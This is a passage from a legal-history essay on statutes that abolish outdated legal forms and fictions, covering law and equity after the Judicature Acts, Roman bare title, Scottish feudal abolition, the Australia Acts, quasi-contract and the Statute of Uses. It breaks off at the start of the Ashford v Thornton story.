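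Later lawyers have argued over the same point using a metaphor about water. Ashburner's textbook *Principles of Equity*, quoted in *The ‘Fusion Fallacy’ Revisited*, describes law and equity as two streams that run in one channel but "do not mingle their waters". In 1978 Lord Diplock said in the House of Lords that the waters "have surely mingled now". According to Maxton's *Some Effects of the Intermingling of Common Law and Equity*, this annoyed several Australian lawyers, including Justice Meagher, who had helped popularise the phrase "fusion fallacy" for the belief that the Acts had merged the two bodies of rules.

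Ashburner gives the better account of what Parliament did in the 1870s. Section 24 preserved both sets of rights, and Parliament changed particular rules expressly. Diplock's remark is more persuasive as a description of what judges did over the next hundred years, when separate courts no longer kept the rules apart.

Lawyers also disagree about how much conflict there was for the general rule in favour of equity to resolve. Cote (1965), in *Ex Parte Maitland*, explains that Maitland thought law and equity had never really conflicted, and that the rule therefore changed very little. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld thought this illogical. The owner for life who wanted to pull down the mansion is a problem for Maitland's view, because the common law allowed him to do it and equity did not. But Chancery could already stop him before 1875. The general rule changed few final results,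 whether or not the two sets of rules conflicted.

### Ratification and new law

The provisions of the Acts fall on both sides of the line.

| Provision | Position before the Acts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair damage by an owner for life (s. 25(3)) | Chancery already stopped it | Ratification |
| Buyer of a debt can sue for it in his own name (s. 25(6)) | He could usually sue in the seller's name | Mostly ratification |
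| Equitable defences in every division (s. 24) | The defendant often needed a second lawsuit | Same final result, for those who could afford it |
| Creditors with security, when a dead person's estate cannot pay its debts (s. 25(1)) | Chancery let them claim the whole debt from the estate | New law |
| Custody of children (s. 25(10)) | Common-law judges strongly favoured the father | New law for many families |
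| Appeals from the common-law side | Losers could appeal in few cases | New law |

The Acts changed how much a secured creditor could recover from a dead debtor's insolvent estate. Suppose the dead man owed a lender £1,000, the lender held security worth £600, and the estate could pay half of each debt. Under the Chancery rule, the lender could claim £500 from the estate and take the other £500 from the sale of the security. The Acts adopted the bankruptcy rule, under which he could claim only for the £400 that the security did not cover. He received £200 on that claim and £600 from the security, or £800 in total, and the other creditors shared the difference. The 1875 Act applied the same rule to failed companies.

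The custody rule affected families with little property. Common-law judges generally returned a young child to the father, even against the mother's claim, unless they feared cruelty or corruption. Chancery paid more attention to the child's interests, but it usually intervened only when the child had property for it to manage. The Act applied Chancery's approach in every division, so a father's legal position depended less on whether his child had money.

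Common-law appeals had been narrow, but from 1875 the loser could appeal against almost any judgment or order. This helped people with good grounds for appeal, though it also let a rich opponent prolong a case.

According to commercialcourt.london's *The Legal Procedure Committee Of 1881*, the judge Charles Bowen believed that the Judicature Acts had extended expensive Chancery procedures, designed for large property disputes, to small claims that seldom needed them. If he was right, the new procedure made some ordinary plaintiffs pay more to enforce the same rights.

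Section 24 is the hardest to classify. For a defendant who could afford a Chancery suit, the Act ratified a result he could already obtain in equity. A poorer defendant with the same defence might have had to give in before 1875 because he could not afford the second lawsuit. After that, he could raise the defence in the original action and win.

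## When the empty form is a title: Rome, Scotland and Australia

After 1875 a trustee with legal title to a farm still had to look after it for the beneficiary. A bare title, which is ownership in name only, involves no such duties. Whoever abolishes a bare title by statute still needs the authority to take it from its holder, and must decide whether to pay him for it.

### Two owners of one Roman slave

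For several centuries Roman law let one person own a thing in name while another owned it in practice. The jurist Gaius described this division in a second-century textbook, translated by Poste (1904) in *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*. Gaius explained that a Roman originally either owned a thing or did not, but that the law later split ownership into two kinds. "Quiritary" ownership, from an old name for Roman citizens, was ownership under the ancient civil law. A "bonitary" owner was someone whom the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice, protected as if he were the owner.

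The split usually began with an informal sale. Slaves, Italian land and working animals such as oxen and horses needed a formal transfer. As Diaz-Bautista Cremades explains in *Actio Publiciana and Mancipatio*, the usual method was a ceremony before at least five witnesses and a man holding scales. The buyer declared that the thing was his, struck the scales with a piece of bronze and gave the bronze to the seller as a symbolic price. The other method was a staged lawsuit, much simpler than the English common recovery. The buyer of a slave, for example, claimed before a magistrate that the slave was already his, the seller kept silent, and the magistrate awarded him the slave. Gaius asked why anyone would go before a magistrate when he could hold the ceremony at home with his friends.

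Suppose Marcus sold a slave to Lucius, took the money and simply handed the slave over. Lucius became the bonitary owner, but Marcus kept the Quiritary title. After a year's possession, or two years for land, Lucius acquired that title without any further act by Marcus.

If Lucius lost the slave to somebody else during the year, the praetor let him sue by the "Publician" action. In the version of Gaius published by the Ames Foundation, the praetor instructed the judge to decide the case as if the buyer had already possessed the slave for a year. This was a true legal fiction, because the defendant could not win by proving that the year had not passed. If Marcus himself tried to take the slave back, Lucius could reply that Marcus had sold and delivered him. Without such protection, Diaz-Bautista Cremades notes, a seller could have profited from his own failure to perform the ceremony.

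Roman lawyers called what Marcus had left *nudum ius Quiritium*, or bare Quiritary title. Nardozza (2013) defines it as the title of an owner who does not enjoy the thing and whose rights another person exercises. Gaius says that a man with only this title to a slave did not have the slave in his power.

In Gaius's time, however, the title still had one use. If Lucius freed the slave before the year was up, the slave received only Latin status, an inferior kind of freedom, and could not make a will. He could become a full Roman citizen if he was freed again by a formal method, but as Poste translates the rule, only Marcus, the Quiritary owner, could do this. The man then counted as Marcus's freedman, although the praetor gave the freedman's estate to Lucius when the freedman died. Lucius could avoid the problem by possessing the slave for a full year before freeing him.

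### Justinian ends the bare title

More than three centuries later, the emperor Justinian abolished the distinction in a short constitution, or imperial law (Code, book 7, title 25). He called the old phrase "by Quiritary right" enigmatic and "void of meaning, and superfluous". He complained that it bewildered young people starting to study law, who had to learn "the useless provisions of ancient enactments". From then on, anyone who held a slave or other property as his own was its full and lawful owner. In the example, Lucius became full owner at once, and Marcus's title disappeared.

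Weber (2015), in *A Hypothesis regarding Justinian's decisiones and the Digest*, dates the constitution to 530 or 531 and includes it among Justinian's "decisions". Most of these settled disputes between earlier jurists, but Weber notes that this one describes no dispute. By then, nobody may have been left to defend the bare title. The surviving wording may not be the original, because Justinian's staff revised many of these laws for the second edition of the Code in 534, and he forbade citing the earlier versions.

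Justinian's authority was not in doubt. Gaius had explained that an emperor's constitution had the force of statute because the emperor held his own power under a statute. Justinian's constitution did not require the title holders' consent or provide for any payment to them. Those who had sold the property had already been paid and had no fair claim to more. But Nardozza lists other ways in which the two kinds of ownership could separate, including the sale of an insolvent person's whole estate, which the debtor had probably not wanted. Even that debtor had lost the use of the property before Justinian's law took away his title.

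The bare title was worth very little by then. After an ordinary sale it had never lasted long, since a buyer who kept the property acquired full ownership within two years. Justinian also ordered in a separate constitution that slaves freed by any lawful method should become Roman citizens whatever their age. Diaz-Bautista Cremades thinks the old ceremony may have disappeared before Justinian because the praetors protected informal buyers, who then had little reason to insist on it. If so, magistrates had changed the substance case by case long before, and Justinian only ratified the result.

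A constitution of October 531, by contrast, changed who owned what. Under the old rule, someone who bought an Italian farm in good faith from a non-owner could become its owner after two years, even if the true owner had not known about the sale. Justinian thought this unjust and extended the period to at least ten years for land, and from one year to three for movable goods. This protected owners at the expense of buyers. Unlike Marcus, who had sold his own property and wanted to keep only the name, these owners had never given up their property.

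### The Scottish superior

Until 28 November 2004, Scottish land law also allowed several owners of the same land. Under the feudal system, a landowner, called a vassal, held land permanently from a "superior". The superior held it from another superior or from the Crown, which was at the top of every chain. A householder might hold her house from a building company, the company from a landed family, and the family from the Crown. People called her the owner, but in law she had *dominium utile*, or useful ownership, while the company and the family each had a kind of ownership called a superiority.

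The superior could have two kinds of right against her. One was to collect feuduty, a fixed annual payment. The other was to enforce "real burdens", permanent conditions in the title that controlled the use of the land, such as a ban on running a shop.

These rights had once been useful. According to the *Report on Abolition of the Feudal System* (1999) by the Scottish Law Commission, an official advisory body on law reform, feuduty helped people buy property before building societies existed, because they could pay a smaller price at the start and an annual sum afterwards. Investors bought superiorities for the secure income. Real burdens controlled building in towns before there were public planning laws, and the Commission thought Scotland's urban landscape owed a great deal to them.

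By the 1990s inflation had made most fixed feuduties trivial, and owners had bought out many others. The *Land Tenure Reform (Scotland) Act 1974* had let owners end a feuduty by paying a lump sum, and had required them to do so when the property was next sold. Most superiorities were now worth less than the legal cost of transferring them. When a superior died, his heirs sometimes did not bother to claim the title, and many householders did not know who their superior was.

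The Commission called the system an "empty shell" for most practical purposes but said it was still open to abuse. A householder who wanted to build an extension or change the use of her property might need the superior's permission, and the superior could charge for it. Donald Dewar, the Secretary of State for Scotland, complained in July 1997 of "unscrupulous superiors" who asked excessive amounts, and said the system made conveyancing more expensive (Hansard). Reid (1999), one of the law commissioners, wrote in *Abolition of the feudal system* that feudalism had become little more than a way of enforcing real burdens or charging money for not enforcing them.

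Some of these charges probably rested on rights that a court would not have enforced. A superior needed a legal interest in enforcing a burden, and Reid found it difficult to see what that interest could be if the superior received no feuduty and owned no land nearby. But a householder who wanted to build soon, or to sell without doubts about her title, might have found it cheaper to pay than to argue, so the superior's title could bring in money even when the power to enforce the burden was weak.

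In 1966 an official committee recommended removing the superiors between the owner and the Crown. The government later decided on complete abolition, but legislation in the 1970s stopped short of that. A briefing on andywightman.scot attributes the delay partly to the lack of time for Scottish bills at Westminster, the same difficulty that had held up Campbell's bill on fines and recoveries. The new Scottish Parliament had more time and passed the *Abolition of Feudal Tenure etc. (Scotland) Act 2000* in May 2000. Its main provisions took effect in November 2004, according to Registers of Scotland's *L62 Abolition of Feudal Tenure*.

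Section 1 abolished the whole system. Section 2 turned the vassal's interest into outright ownership and ended every other feudal estate in the land. A mortgage or other right over the house continued, so a lender did not lose its security when the legal name of the borrower's ownership changed. The Crown lost its position at the top of the chain, which it still has in England. It kept various other property rights in Scotland, as the Land Reform Review Group's *The land of Scotland and the common good* points out.

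### What superiors were paid

The Act abolished feuduty and let the former superior claim a single payment in its place. Section 9 set the amount by reference to 2½ per cent Consolidated Stock, a government bond that paid £2.50 a year on every £100 of its face value. The former vassal had to pay whatever it would have cost, at the market price just before abolition, to buy enough of this stock to produce the old feuduty every year:

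*Payment = annual feuduty × market price of £100 of stock ÷ 2.5*

Suppose a householder had owed feuduty of £10 a year and the stock stood at £50 for each £100 of face value. The superior would have needed stock with a face value of £400 to produce £10 a year, and that stock would have cost £200. The householder would therefore have owed £200, or twenty years' feuduty. At a stock price of £60, she would have owed £240. The 1974 Act had already used the same method for feuduties that owners chose to buy out.

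The superior had to claim the money by serving a notice within two years, and the householder then had 56 days to pay. If the payment was £50 or more, he also had to send her a form offering instalments, and she did not have to pay without it. A householder who chose instalments on a £200 debt paid an extra £20 when she returned the form, and then five half-yearly payments of £40. For a feuduty of £1, the total compensation at the same stock price was only £20, and many superiors probably decided it was not worth claiming.

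Under the formula, a superior received the market value of the income he was losing, but nothing for the superiority itself or for lost fees for waiving burdens. Reid explained that Parliament had refused to compensate superiors for these fees in 1970, when it first allowed owners to have burdens varied or removed, and the Commission saw no reason to change that policy.

The Commission made one exception, for burdens that had reserved the future development value of land, and the Act adopted a scheme of this kind. Suppose a landowner had sold a village a field worth £20,000 for £2,000, on condition that the village used it only for a sports ground. Abolition alone would have removed the condition and let the village sell the field for housing and keep the whole profit. Under the scheme Reid describes, a superior who had registered a notice in time could claim compensation if somebody used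 the land for a forbidden purpose within twenty years. The payment was the smaller of his original loss and the owner's gain, so here it could not exceed £18,000.

### Powers that superiors could keep

The Act also let superiors keep some burdens that protected a real interest. A superior who lived next door to land he had sold, for example, might have good reason to stop anyone building a factory there. Before abolition day he could register a notice attaching the right to his own house. After abolition, he could enforce it as a neighbour rather than as a superior.

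For most burdens of this kind, the superior needed a permanent building where people lived or gathered within 100 metres of the restricted land. Reid wrote that the Commission wanted to stop superiors preserving feudal control by registering notices indiscriminately. A superior also had to swear or affirm before a notary that the information in the notice was true to the best of his knowledge.

| What the superior had | What happened to it | Payment |
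|---|---|---|
| Feuduty | It ended | Lump sum, if he claimed it within two years |
| Burden protecting a building within 100 metres | He could keep it as a neighbour | None |
| Right to enter or use the land, or to buy it back | He could attach it to other land he owned | None |
| Burden for conservation | An approved conservation body could keep it | None |
| Sporting rights | He could turn them into separate property | None |
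| Burden reserving development value | It ended | Later payment in some cases |
| Other burdens that only he could enforce | They ended | None |
| Minerals he had reserved, and land he had never granted out | He became outright owner | None |

Registers of Scotland's *Abolition of Feudal Tenure and Former Superiority Title Sheets* explains the rule on sporting rights, which also required a notice. Most of these savings required the superior to act before the deadline. Superiors had more than four years between the passing of the Act and abolition day, but a superior who had forgotten his title, or did not know he had inherited it, lost the right by default.

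The Scottish Act was harsher on people in the middle of a lawsuit than the Fines and Recoveries Act, which had let pending cases continue. Section 17 treated a superior's pending action to enforce an abolished burden as abandoned, and it cancelled orders that courts had already made. It did not affect claims for damages or other money.

Requiring every superior's consent would have made the reform impossible, because nobody knew who many of them were. But under the Scotland Act 1998, an Act of the Scottish Parliament is not law if it is incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects possessions. Reid reported that the Commission had studied the case law and thought its proposals as a whole were compatible. Compensating superiors for lost feuduty and letting them preserve important burdens made this conclusion easier to defend.

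The Act was a ratifying statute with respect to the householder's possession of her home, since she already lived there, could sell the house and took any increase in its value. But it changed control over land use in substance, because some superiors lost a power to refuse permission and some lost money they had been collecting for granting it.

### Who could enforce the old conditions?

Abolishing superiors left a problem on estates where the conditions were still useful. If the titles of forty houses all forbade commercial use, and only the builder, as superior, could enforce the ban, abolition would have freed every house from it on the same day. A family that had paid more to live on a quiet residential street could then have found a car repair business next door.

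The Title Conditions (Scotland) Act 2003 dealt with this by giving neighbours new enforcement rights. Section 53 applied to properties under a "common scheme", such as the houses on one estate. Section 52 restated older, already complicated rules about when neighbours had an implied right to enforce each other's conditions. Some owners gained a power over their neighbours that previously only the superior had.

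It was hard to tell which owners could object. According to Scottish Legal News' *Law on real burdens 'too difficult to apply' and should be reformed*, section 53 gave examples of related properties where it should have given clear rules. A buyer who wanted to convert a house into a dental surgery might have to work out whether one next-door neighbour, all forty households or people on the next street could object. The Scottish Law Commission found that the uncertainty delayed sales and added to their cost, which had been one of the complaints against the feudal system.

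The Commission proposed replacing both sections. Owners could enforce a condition from an old common scheme if their flats were in the same building, if the scheme provided for common management, if the same deed had imposed the conditions on their properties, or if they shared certain common property. Certain owners no more than 20 metres apart could also enforce it. Anyone who would lose an implied right under the new rules could preserve it by registering a notice.

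These proposals would make it easier to identify who has a right to object, although any fixed distance will produce some odd results at the boundary. The difficulty arose because the superior's power had two uses. A distant company that sold permissions was easy to do without, but the same power could protect a street from a use that nearly everyone living there opposed. Parliament could end the company's title in two short sections, but it had to give someone else the power to protect the street.

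### Westminster's power over Australia

In 1985 the British Parliament still had the legal power to make laws for the Australian states, though no British government planned to use it against their wishes. The power was closer to a bare title than to a legal fiction, because British constitutional law still recognised Westminster as a lawmaker for places that had long governed themselves.

The federal government was already free of most of this authority. Under the Statute of Westminster of 1931, which Australia adopted in 1942, a new British Act could become part of federal law only if it declared that Australia had requested and consented to it. The states did not have the same protection. The Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865 still applied to them, so a state law was void if it conflicted with a British Act that extended to the state.

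The Australia Acts of 1986 ended the British Parliament's power to legislate for Australia. Under section 1, no later Act of that Parliament extends to the Commonwealth of Australia, a state or a territory as part of its law. Other sections released the states from the 1865 Act and ended the British government's responsibility for governing any state.

The parliaments in Canberra and London passed separate Acts, with nearly identical terms, because there was disagreement over who had authority to end Westminster's power. Both Acts took effect at the same moment on 3 March 1986.

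On the traditional British view, the power belonged to Westminster, so only Westminster could give it up. An Australian court that accepted this view might doubt an Act passed by the Australian Parliament alone. Section 51(xxxviii) of the Australian constitution seemed to help. It allows the federal Parliament, at the request or with the agreement of all the state parliaments directly concerned, to use powers that only the British Parliament could exercise when the constitution was established. All six state parliaments made the request. But governments had rarely used this provision, and lawyers could not be certain that it was broad enough to free the states from British law.

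A British Act alone would have had a different weakness, because Westminster cannot normally stop a future Parliament from repealing its Acts and so could in theory have taken the power back. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the Empire, had considered the same point about Canada in 1935. Lord Sankey said that Westminster could, as a matter of abstract law, repeal the relevant protection in the Statute of Westminster, but that this was theory and had "no relation to realities". Many Australians also disliked the idea of their country's independence depending on a British statute. Lionel Murphy, a judge of the High Court of Australia, had gone further in the 1970s, arguing that Westminster's power over Australia had already ended at federation in 1901.

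Passing both Acts allowed government to proceed without first settling the argument. A court could rely on the British Act if it thought Westminster's consent necessary, or on the Australian Act if it looked to the Australian constitution. Seventeen years later, in *Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003), a majority of the High Court accepted the Australian Act as a valid use of section 51(xxxviii).

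Westminster passed its own Act consenting to the loss of its right to legislate for Australia, and Australia paid nothing. The right brought Britain no income, and using it without Australian agreement would have caused a serious political dispute. In Scotland, the Parliament also paid nothing for superiorities without feuduty, which similarly brought in no income. Britain had no practical reason to refuse consent, but its consent mattered because it removed a legal doubt.

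However, some of the other powers the Acts ended were still in use. People who lost a case in a state supreme court could often appeal to the Privy Council in London. The Acts ended these appeals, except those already under way, and made the High Court of Australia the final court for these disputes, so litigants could no longer choose to have them decided in London.

British ministers also still formally advised the Queen on appointing state governors. They usually accepted a state's wishes, but in 1976 they refused to support extending the term of Queensland's governor, Sir Colin Hannah, who had publicly criticised the federal government. After 1986 the state premier advised the Queen directly, so on this point the Acts moved a power that British ministers had used only ten years before.

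Heather Hill won a Senate seat for Queensland in 1998 while a citizen of both Britain and Australia. The Australian constitution disqualifies citizens of a "foreign power" from sitting in the federal Parliament. In *Sue v Hill* (1999), a majority of the High Court held that Britain had become a foreign power by the time of her election, and she lost the seat. The majority relied partly on the Australia Acts, which had ended Westminster's power to legislate for Australia.

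## What outlives the abolished form

By the time Parliament stops lawyers from pleading a false statement, judges may already be basing decisions on it. The Common Law Procedure Act 1852 let creditors sue without pleading promises that their debtors had never made. But English judges went on implying such promises in other cases well into the twentieth century, and some people with good claims lost as a result.

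### Three types of fiction

Shmilovits divides the old fictions into three types by what they did. A "jurisdictional" fiction affected only which court could hear a case. An "auxiliary" fiction changed the law, but no lawyer took it seriously as a reason for the result. An "essential" fiction was the stated ground for the result.

The false claim that a plaintiff owed the Crown money was jurisdictional, because it only brought a private debt into the Exchequer. John Doe's lease seems to fit the auxiliary type. It let landowners use a tenant's action, but no judge thought that leasing a farm to Doe made Anne Carter its owner.

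In Shmilovits's view, jurisdictional and auxiliary fictions "disappeared seamlessly" when Parliament abolished the forms of action, but essential fictions "survived, even festered". The old procedure had confined the essential fictions, and without it they turned from harmless tools into obstacles to justice. This is plausible because each form of action had its own precedents, where a lawyer could look up whether the action covered his client's facts, so a false reason for the rule did little harm. Once the forms had gone, lawyers had to argue from the reason itself.

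### Promises that nobody made

The main example is quasi-contract, the law about money that a person must pay even though he never agreed to pay it and may have done nothing wrong. If a customer accidentally pays a bill twice, the shopkeeper has to return the second payment. *Restitution* (Allsop, 2015) describes how lawyers came to bring such claims in an action meant for broken promises.

That action was called assumpsit, Latin for "he undertook". Creditors liked it because a jury tried the case, whereas in the older action of debt the defendant could escape by wager of law. The judges of King's Bench began to presume the necessary promise whenever there was a debt, but Common Pleas refused to follow them. In *Slade's Case* (1602) the judges of all three common-law courts met to settle the dispute, and the King's Bench view won. At first the presumption was close to the truth, since someone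 who buys a crop usually means to pay for it.

By about 1700 plaintiffs were using the action against people who had agreed to nothing, to recover fines under local bye-laws, customary fees, and money paid by mistake or obtained by fraud. Chief Justice Holt asked how a court could imply anyone's agreement "when a fine is imposed on a man against his will", but other judges allowed the claims. William Blackstone later tried to supply the missing agreement by supposing that every member of a community had contracted to obey its rules, but on that reasoning every legal duty would be a contract.

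Lord Mansfield offered a better explanation in *Moses v Macferlan* (1760). Moses had signed over promissory notes to Macferlan, who agreed in writing not to hold him liable if the original debtor failed to pay. Macferlan sued him anyway, in a small-debts court that refused to consider the agreement, and Moses had to pay £6. When Moses sued to get it back, Macferlan's side objected that nobody could presume a promise to refund money a court had awarded. Mansfield replied that if natural justice obliged Macferlan to refund the money, the law implied a debt. The judges agreed, in the text reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Unjust Enrichment*, that Moses could recover what Macferlan had "got and kept from him iniquitously".

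Mansfield's reasoning did not need a promise, but most English judges kept the imaginary one. "Natural justice" gave lawyers little help in predicting which payments their clients could recover. Later courts refused to order refunds of money paid under a mistaken judgment, although Mansfield had ordered something close to that for Moses.

### From a formality to a reason for refusing

After Parliament abolished the forms of action, lawyers needed another way to classify claims, so they divided claims into contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs). If a customer paid a shopkeeper twice, the shopkeeper had committed no tort, so lawyers put the customer's claim for repayment under contract, where it needed a promise.

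In *Sinclair v Brougham* (1914), a building society had run a bank without legal power to do so. When the society failed, the depositors sued in quasi-contract to recover their money because their contracts were void. Lord Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, held that every such claim belonged to either contract or tort, and that a court could imply a promise only "if such a contract would be valid if it really existed". An actual promise to repay the deposits would have been void, so the court could not imply one.

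The argument against the depositors was serious, because repaying them in full would have come close to enforcing a contract that the law had made void. The House of Lords could have asked whether the limits on building societies required it to refuse them full repayment. Instead it asked whether an imaginary promise was valid, which did not answer that question. The House partly avoided the result of its own reasoning by using equity to trace the deposits into the society's remaining assets. The depositors then shared equally with the shareholders in what remained after outside creditors were paid. The lower courts would have put the depositors behind the shareholders as well.

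### The case of the £1,900 cheque

In *United Australia Ltd v Barclays Bank Ltd* (1940), a House of Lords case, a company nearly lost £1,900 because of the imaginary promise. United Australia had received a cheque for that amount from a debtor company. United Australia's secretary, Emons, had no authority to sign cheques over, but he signed this one over to M.F.G. Trust, a company of which he was a director. Barclays collected the money for M.F.G. without enquiring.

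When United Australia discovered that the money was gone, it sued M.F.G., claiming the £1,900 either as a loan or in quasi-contract. During that lawsuit it obtained a copy of the cheque, which showed that Barclays had collected the money. M.F.G. went into liquidation before the trial, and United Australia recovered nothing. In 1937 it sued Barclays for dealing wrongfully with the cheque.

By the time of the trial, everyone agreed that Barclays would have been liable without the earlier lawsuit. The bank argued that United Australia had "waived the tort" by suing M.F.G. on an implied promise to repay the money. It said a claimant who relied on such a promise could no longer say that anyone had taken the money wrongfully, so Emons must have had authority to sign the cheque over and the bank had done nothing wrong. The trial judge found it hard to see why a lawsuit against M.F.G. should benefit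 a bank that had taken no part in it, but he thought he had to rule for the bank. The Court of Appeal agreed.

The House of Lords reversed the decision in August 1940 and awarded United Australia the £1,900 with interest. The company had been choosing between two remedies for the same wrong. Asking for its money back did not mean it approved of what Emons had done, and a lawsuit that produced nothing did not prevent it from pursuing the other remedy. In the best-known passage of *United Australia Ltd v Barclays Bank Ltd*, Lord Atkin compared the old forms to ghosts "clanking their mediaeval chains" and told judges to pass through them.

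Not every judge did so at once. In *Transvaal & Delagoa Bay Investment Co Ltd v Atkinson and Wife* (1944, All England Law Reports), a man obtained cheques by fraud and paid them into the account of his wife, who did not know where the money came from. She passed half back to him. The judge held the husband liable but not the wife, partly because he could not imply a contract between her and the company that had lost the money. If she had already spent the half she kept innocently, that was a fair reason to protect her, but it had nothing to do with contracts.

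Lord Wright had put the better view in 1942. He said that Mansfield had implied a debt, which was different from implying a promise. The law created the obligation to repay, so such claims formed a third category beside contract and tort. The higher courts took decades to accept this. Allsop notes that as late as 1978 Lord Diplock denied that English law had a general doctrine of unjust enrichment, meaning a duty to return gains that one has no right to keep.

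In 1987 the High Court of Australia rejected the implied promise as the basis for a builder's claim to the fair value of work done under a contract that a statute made unenforceable. The builder and his customer had made a real agreement, so it made little sense to imagine a second one. The House of Lords accepted unjust enrichment as a separate ground for claims in 1991. Five years later it overruled *Sinclair v Brougham* in a dispute between a bank and a London council (Smith 1996, *WD at last*). The bank wanted compound interest on money it had paid under a void contract, but the House allowed only simple interest, by three to two. *Simple Interest Only*, a note on the case, blames the historic division between common law and equity.

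Long before Shmilovits, Maitland told his students that the English had buried the forms of action, "but they still rule us from their graves". He was explaining why anyone should study obsolete procedure. He had once wanted to say a little about seisin, the old legal term for possession of land, but found he could not without first explaining the forms of action. His point is wider than Shmilovits's because it covers rules that contain no falsehood. For example, an owner whose goods somebody wrongly keeps still sues for "conversion", a word that comes from the old story about losing and finding.

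### How fictions die, and how they change their names

In three articles of 1930 and 1931, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described two ways a fiction can end. People may stop using it, as English lawyers stopped using John Doe. Or they may keep the words but gradually change the meaning until the statement is true.

Calling a company a "person" is an example of a change in meaning. The statement is false if the word means a human being, but lawyers now use it for anything that can own property, make contracts and sue, which includes companies. In *Recovering legal fictions*, Del Mar (2013) therefore thinks that legal personality is better described as an artificial concept than as a false one.

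A fiction that ends in this way leaves its old word behind, and people may draw new conclusions from the word. Fuller thought of fictions as scaffolding that lawyers could remove after use. Soifer, in *Reviewing Legal Fictions*, replies that fictions "do not hold still". His example is the spread of corporate personality in American constitutional law since an 1886 Supreme Court case about a railway company. A company's power to own land and sign contracts does not settle whether it should have constitutional rights, but calling it a person probably made it easier to grant them.

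Lawyers also gave fictions a new label, "constructive", which usually means that a court will treat something as having happened when it did not. A buyer has "constructive notice" of a fact that he did not know but should have discovered. On one view, lawyers dropped the word "fiction" because Bentham had made it disreputable, but continued the practice under the new label.

Jeremiah Smith (1917), in *Surviving Fictions*, quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1912 complaint that speaking of "constructive presence" used the language of fiction and so hindered precise analysis. The United States Supreme Court had just allowed men who had conspired elsewhere to be tried in Washington because a fellow conspirator had acted there. Smith wanted lawyers to follow Bentham's advice and translate every surviving fiction into plain language. In plain language, the rule in this case is that a conspirator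 can be tried wherever any member of the group acts. People can then argue about whether that rule is fair without discussing where the defendants were.

English judges invented new fictions after 1852, although Bentham, who died in 1832, had thought that nobody was likely to commit that crime again. The 1852 Act had removed only particular false statements, so judges were still free to make up others. In *Collen v Wright* (1857), a land agent honestly but wrongly believed that a landowner had authorised him to grant a lease. The tenant had spent money trying to enforce the lease, and the court made the agent's estate pay on the ground that he had impliedly promised that he had authority.

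### Fictions as trials of a new rule

Fuller doubted that a fiction was ever really convenient if the judge could state the new rule openly. Del Mar (2013), in *Legal fictions and legal change*, defends fictions as a way for courts to try out a rule before adopting it. Suppose a claimant deserves to win but cannot prove one of the facts the law requires. The judge can help this claimant by treating that fact as proved, without announcing a rule for everyone. Later judges can see how the new rule works, then either adopt it openly or go back to requiring proof.

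Three of the cases that Del Mar cites followed roughly this course. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), a man who cleaned out brick kilns had to cycle home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers, and he developed a skin disease. Doctors could say that a shower would have reduced the risk, but not that it would have prevented the disease. The House of Lords treated the added risk as if he had proved that the lack of showers helped cause the disease. In 1988 the House refused to do the same for a baby who had lost his sight after hospital treatment and whose blindness had several possible causes. It denied that *McGhee* had created a new rule. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with an asbestos cancer could not show which employer's dust had caused it, and the House openly made an exception to the usual requirement of proof.

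The trial had taken thirty years, and for much of that time injured workers could not have known whether they had a claim. Still, the judges ended with a rule they could state truthfully and limit to certain cases. Del Mar's defence works less well for quasi-contract, where the implied promise lasted nearly three centuries even though Mansfield had proposed an honest replacement in 1760. By 1914 judges were deducing results from the promise instead of testing whether it produced good ones.

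### The Statute of Uses

The gap between form and substance can also return after a statute has closed it. In the late Middle Ages, many English landowners transferred their land to friends, who held it "to the use of" the landowners and their families. The friends became the legal owners, but Chancery made them let the family live on the land and take its profits.

This arrangement let a landowner instruct his friends about who should benefit from the land after his death, even though the common law did not let most landowners leave land by will. His family also avoided the payments that a feudal lord could claim when a landowner died and his heir inherited, because the friends were the legal owners and did not all die at once. The king, at the top of the feudal chain, lost the most from this.

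In 1536 Henry VIII obtained the Statute of Uses from Parliament. Where one person held land to the use of another, the Statute automatically moved the legal title to the person with the use. It required no deed and no payment to the first person, who in most cases had held only a bare title.

Like a ratifying statute, the Statute of Uses of 1536 matched form to substance by making the people who already enjoyed the land its legal owners. Parliament did this so that the king could collect the feudal payments that came with legal title. The change also took away families' means of leaving land by will. Rebels in the north of England demanded the Statute's repeal later that year, and in 1540 Parliament let landowners leave most of their land by will.

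The Statute restored property to the common law "at least in part", in the words of the Ames Foundation's *English Legal History*, and lawyers made good use of the gaps it left. It did not apply to leases, or where the legal owner had duties to perform, such as collecting the rents and paying them to the family.

The most important gap came from *Tyrrel's Case* (1557), in which the common-law judges held that a second use was void because it contradicted the first. If a landowner transferred a farm to Adams, to the use of Brown, to the use of Clark, the Statute moved the title from Adams to Brown but not on to Clark, and at common law Brown could keep the farm for himself.

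The landowner had plainly wanted Clark to benefit, and by the middle of the seventeenth century the Chancery was making people in Brown's position hold the land for people in Clark's. After Parliament abolished the main feudal payments in 1660, the Crown had little reason to object. Conveyancers learned to write that the land went "unto and to the use of" Brown "in trust for" Clark, which made Brown the legal owner and gave Clark the benefit. Lawyers called this arrangement a trust, and it separated legal ownership from benefit just as the old use had done.

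In 1738 Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, said that the Statute of Uses had had "no other effect than to add at most three words to a conveyance". He exaggerated, because it had also allowed new kinds of private deed for transferring land. But he was right that it had not stopped people from putting land in one person's name in trust for another. Nobody seems to have missed the Roman bare title after Justinian abolished it, because it no longer did anything useful. English landowners, however, still needed an owner who would look after land for their young children, married daughters and later generations. Parliament repealed the Statute in 1925 but kept the trust.

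## Old forms used again, and forms never abolished

Many outdated legal forms have never been abolished. Members of the House of Commons still resign by accepting a Crown office with no duties or pay. In theory, every freeholder in England still holds land from the Crown. People still call shareholders the owners of companies that managers run. Trial by battle might also have survived if a man accused of murder had not asked for it in 1817, which led Parliament to abolish it.

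### Ashford v Thornton

On 27 May 1817 a young servant named Mary Ashford drowned in a pit in Warwickshire. Abraham Thornton, a builder's son who had spent part of the night with her, stood trial in August for her murder. Several witnesses had seen him walking calmly about two miles away, so soon after she was last seen alive that he could hardly have killed her. The jury acquitted him in six minutes. Much of the public thought his witnesses had lied, and people raised money to have him tried again.

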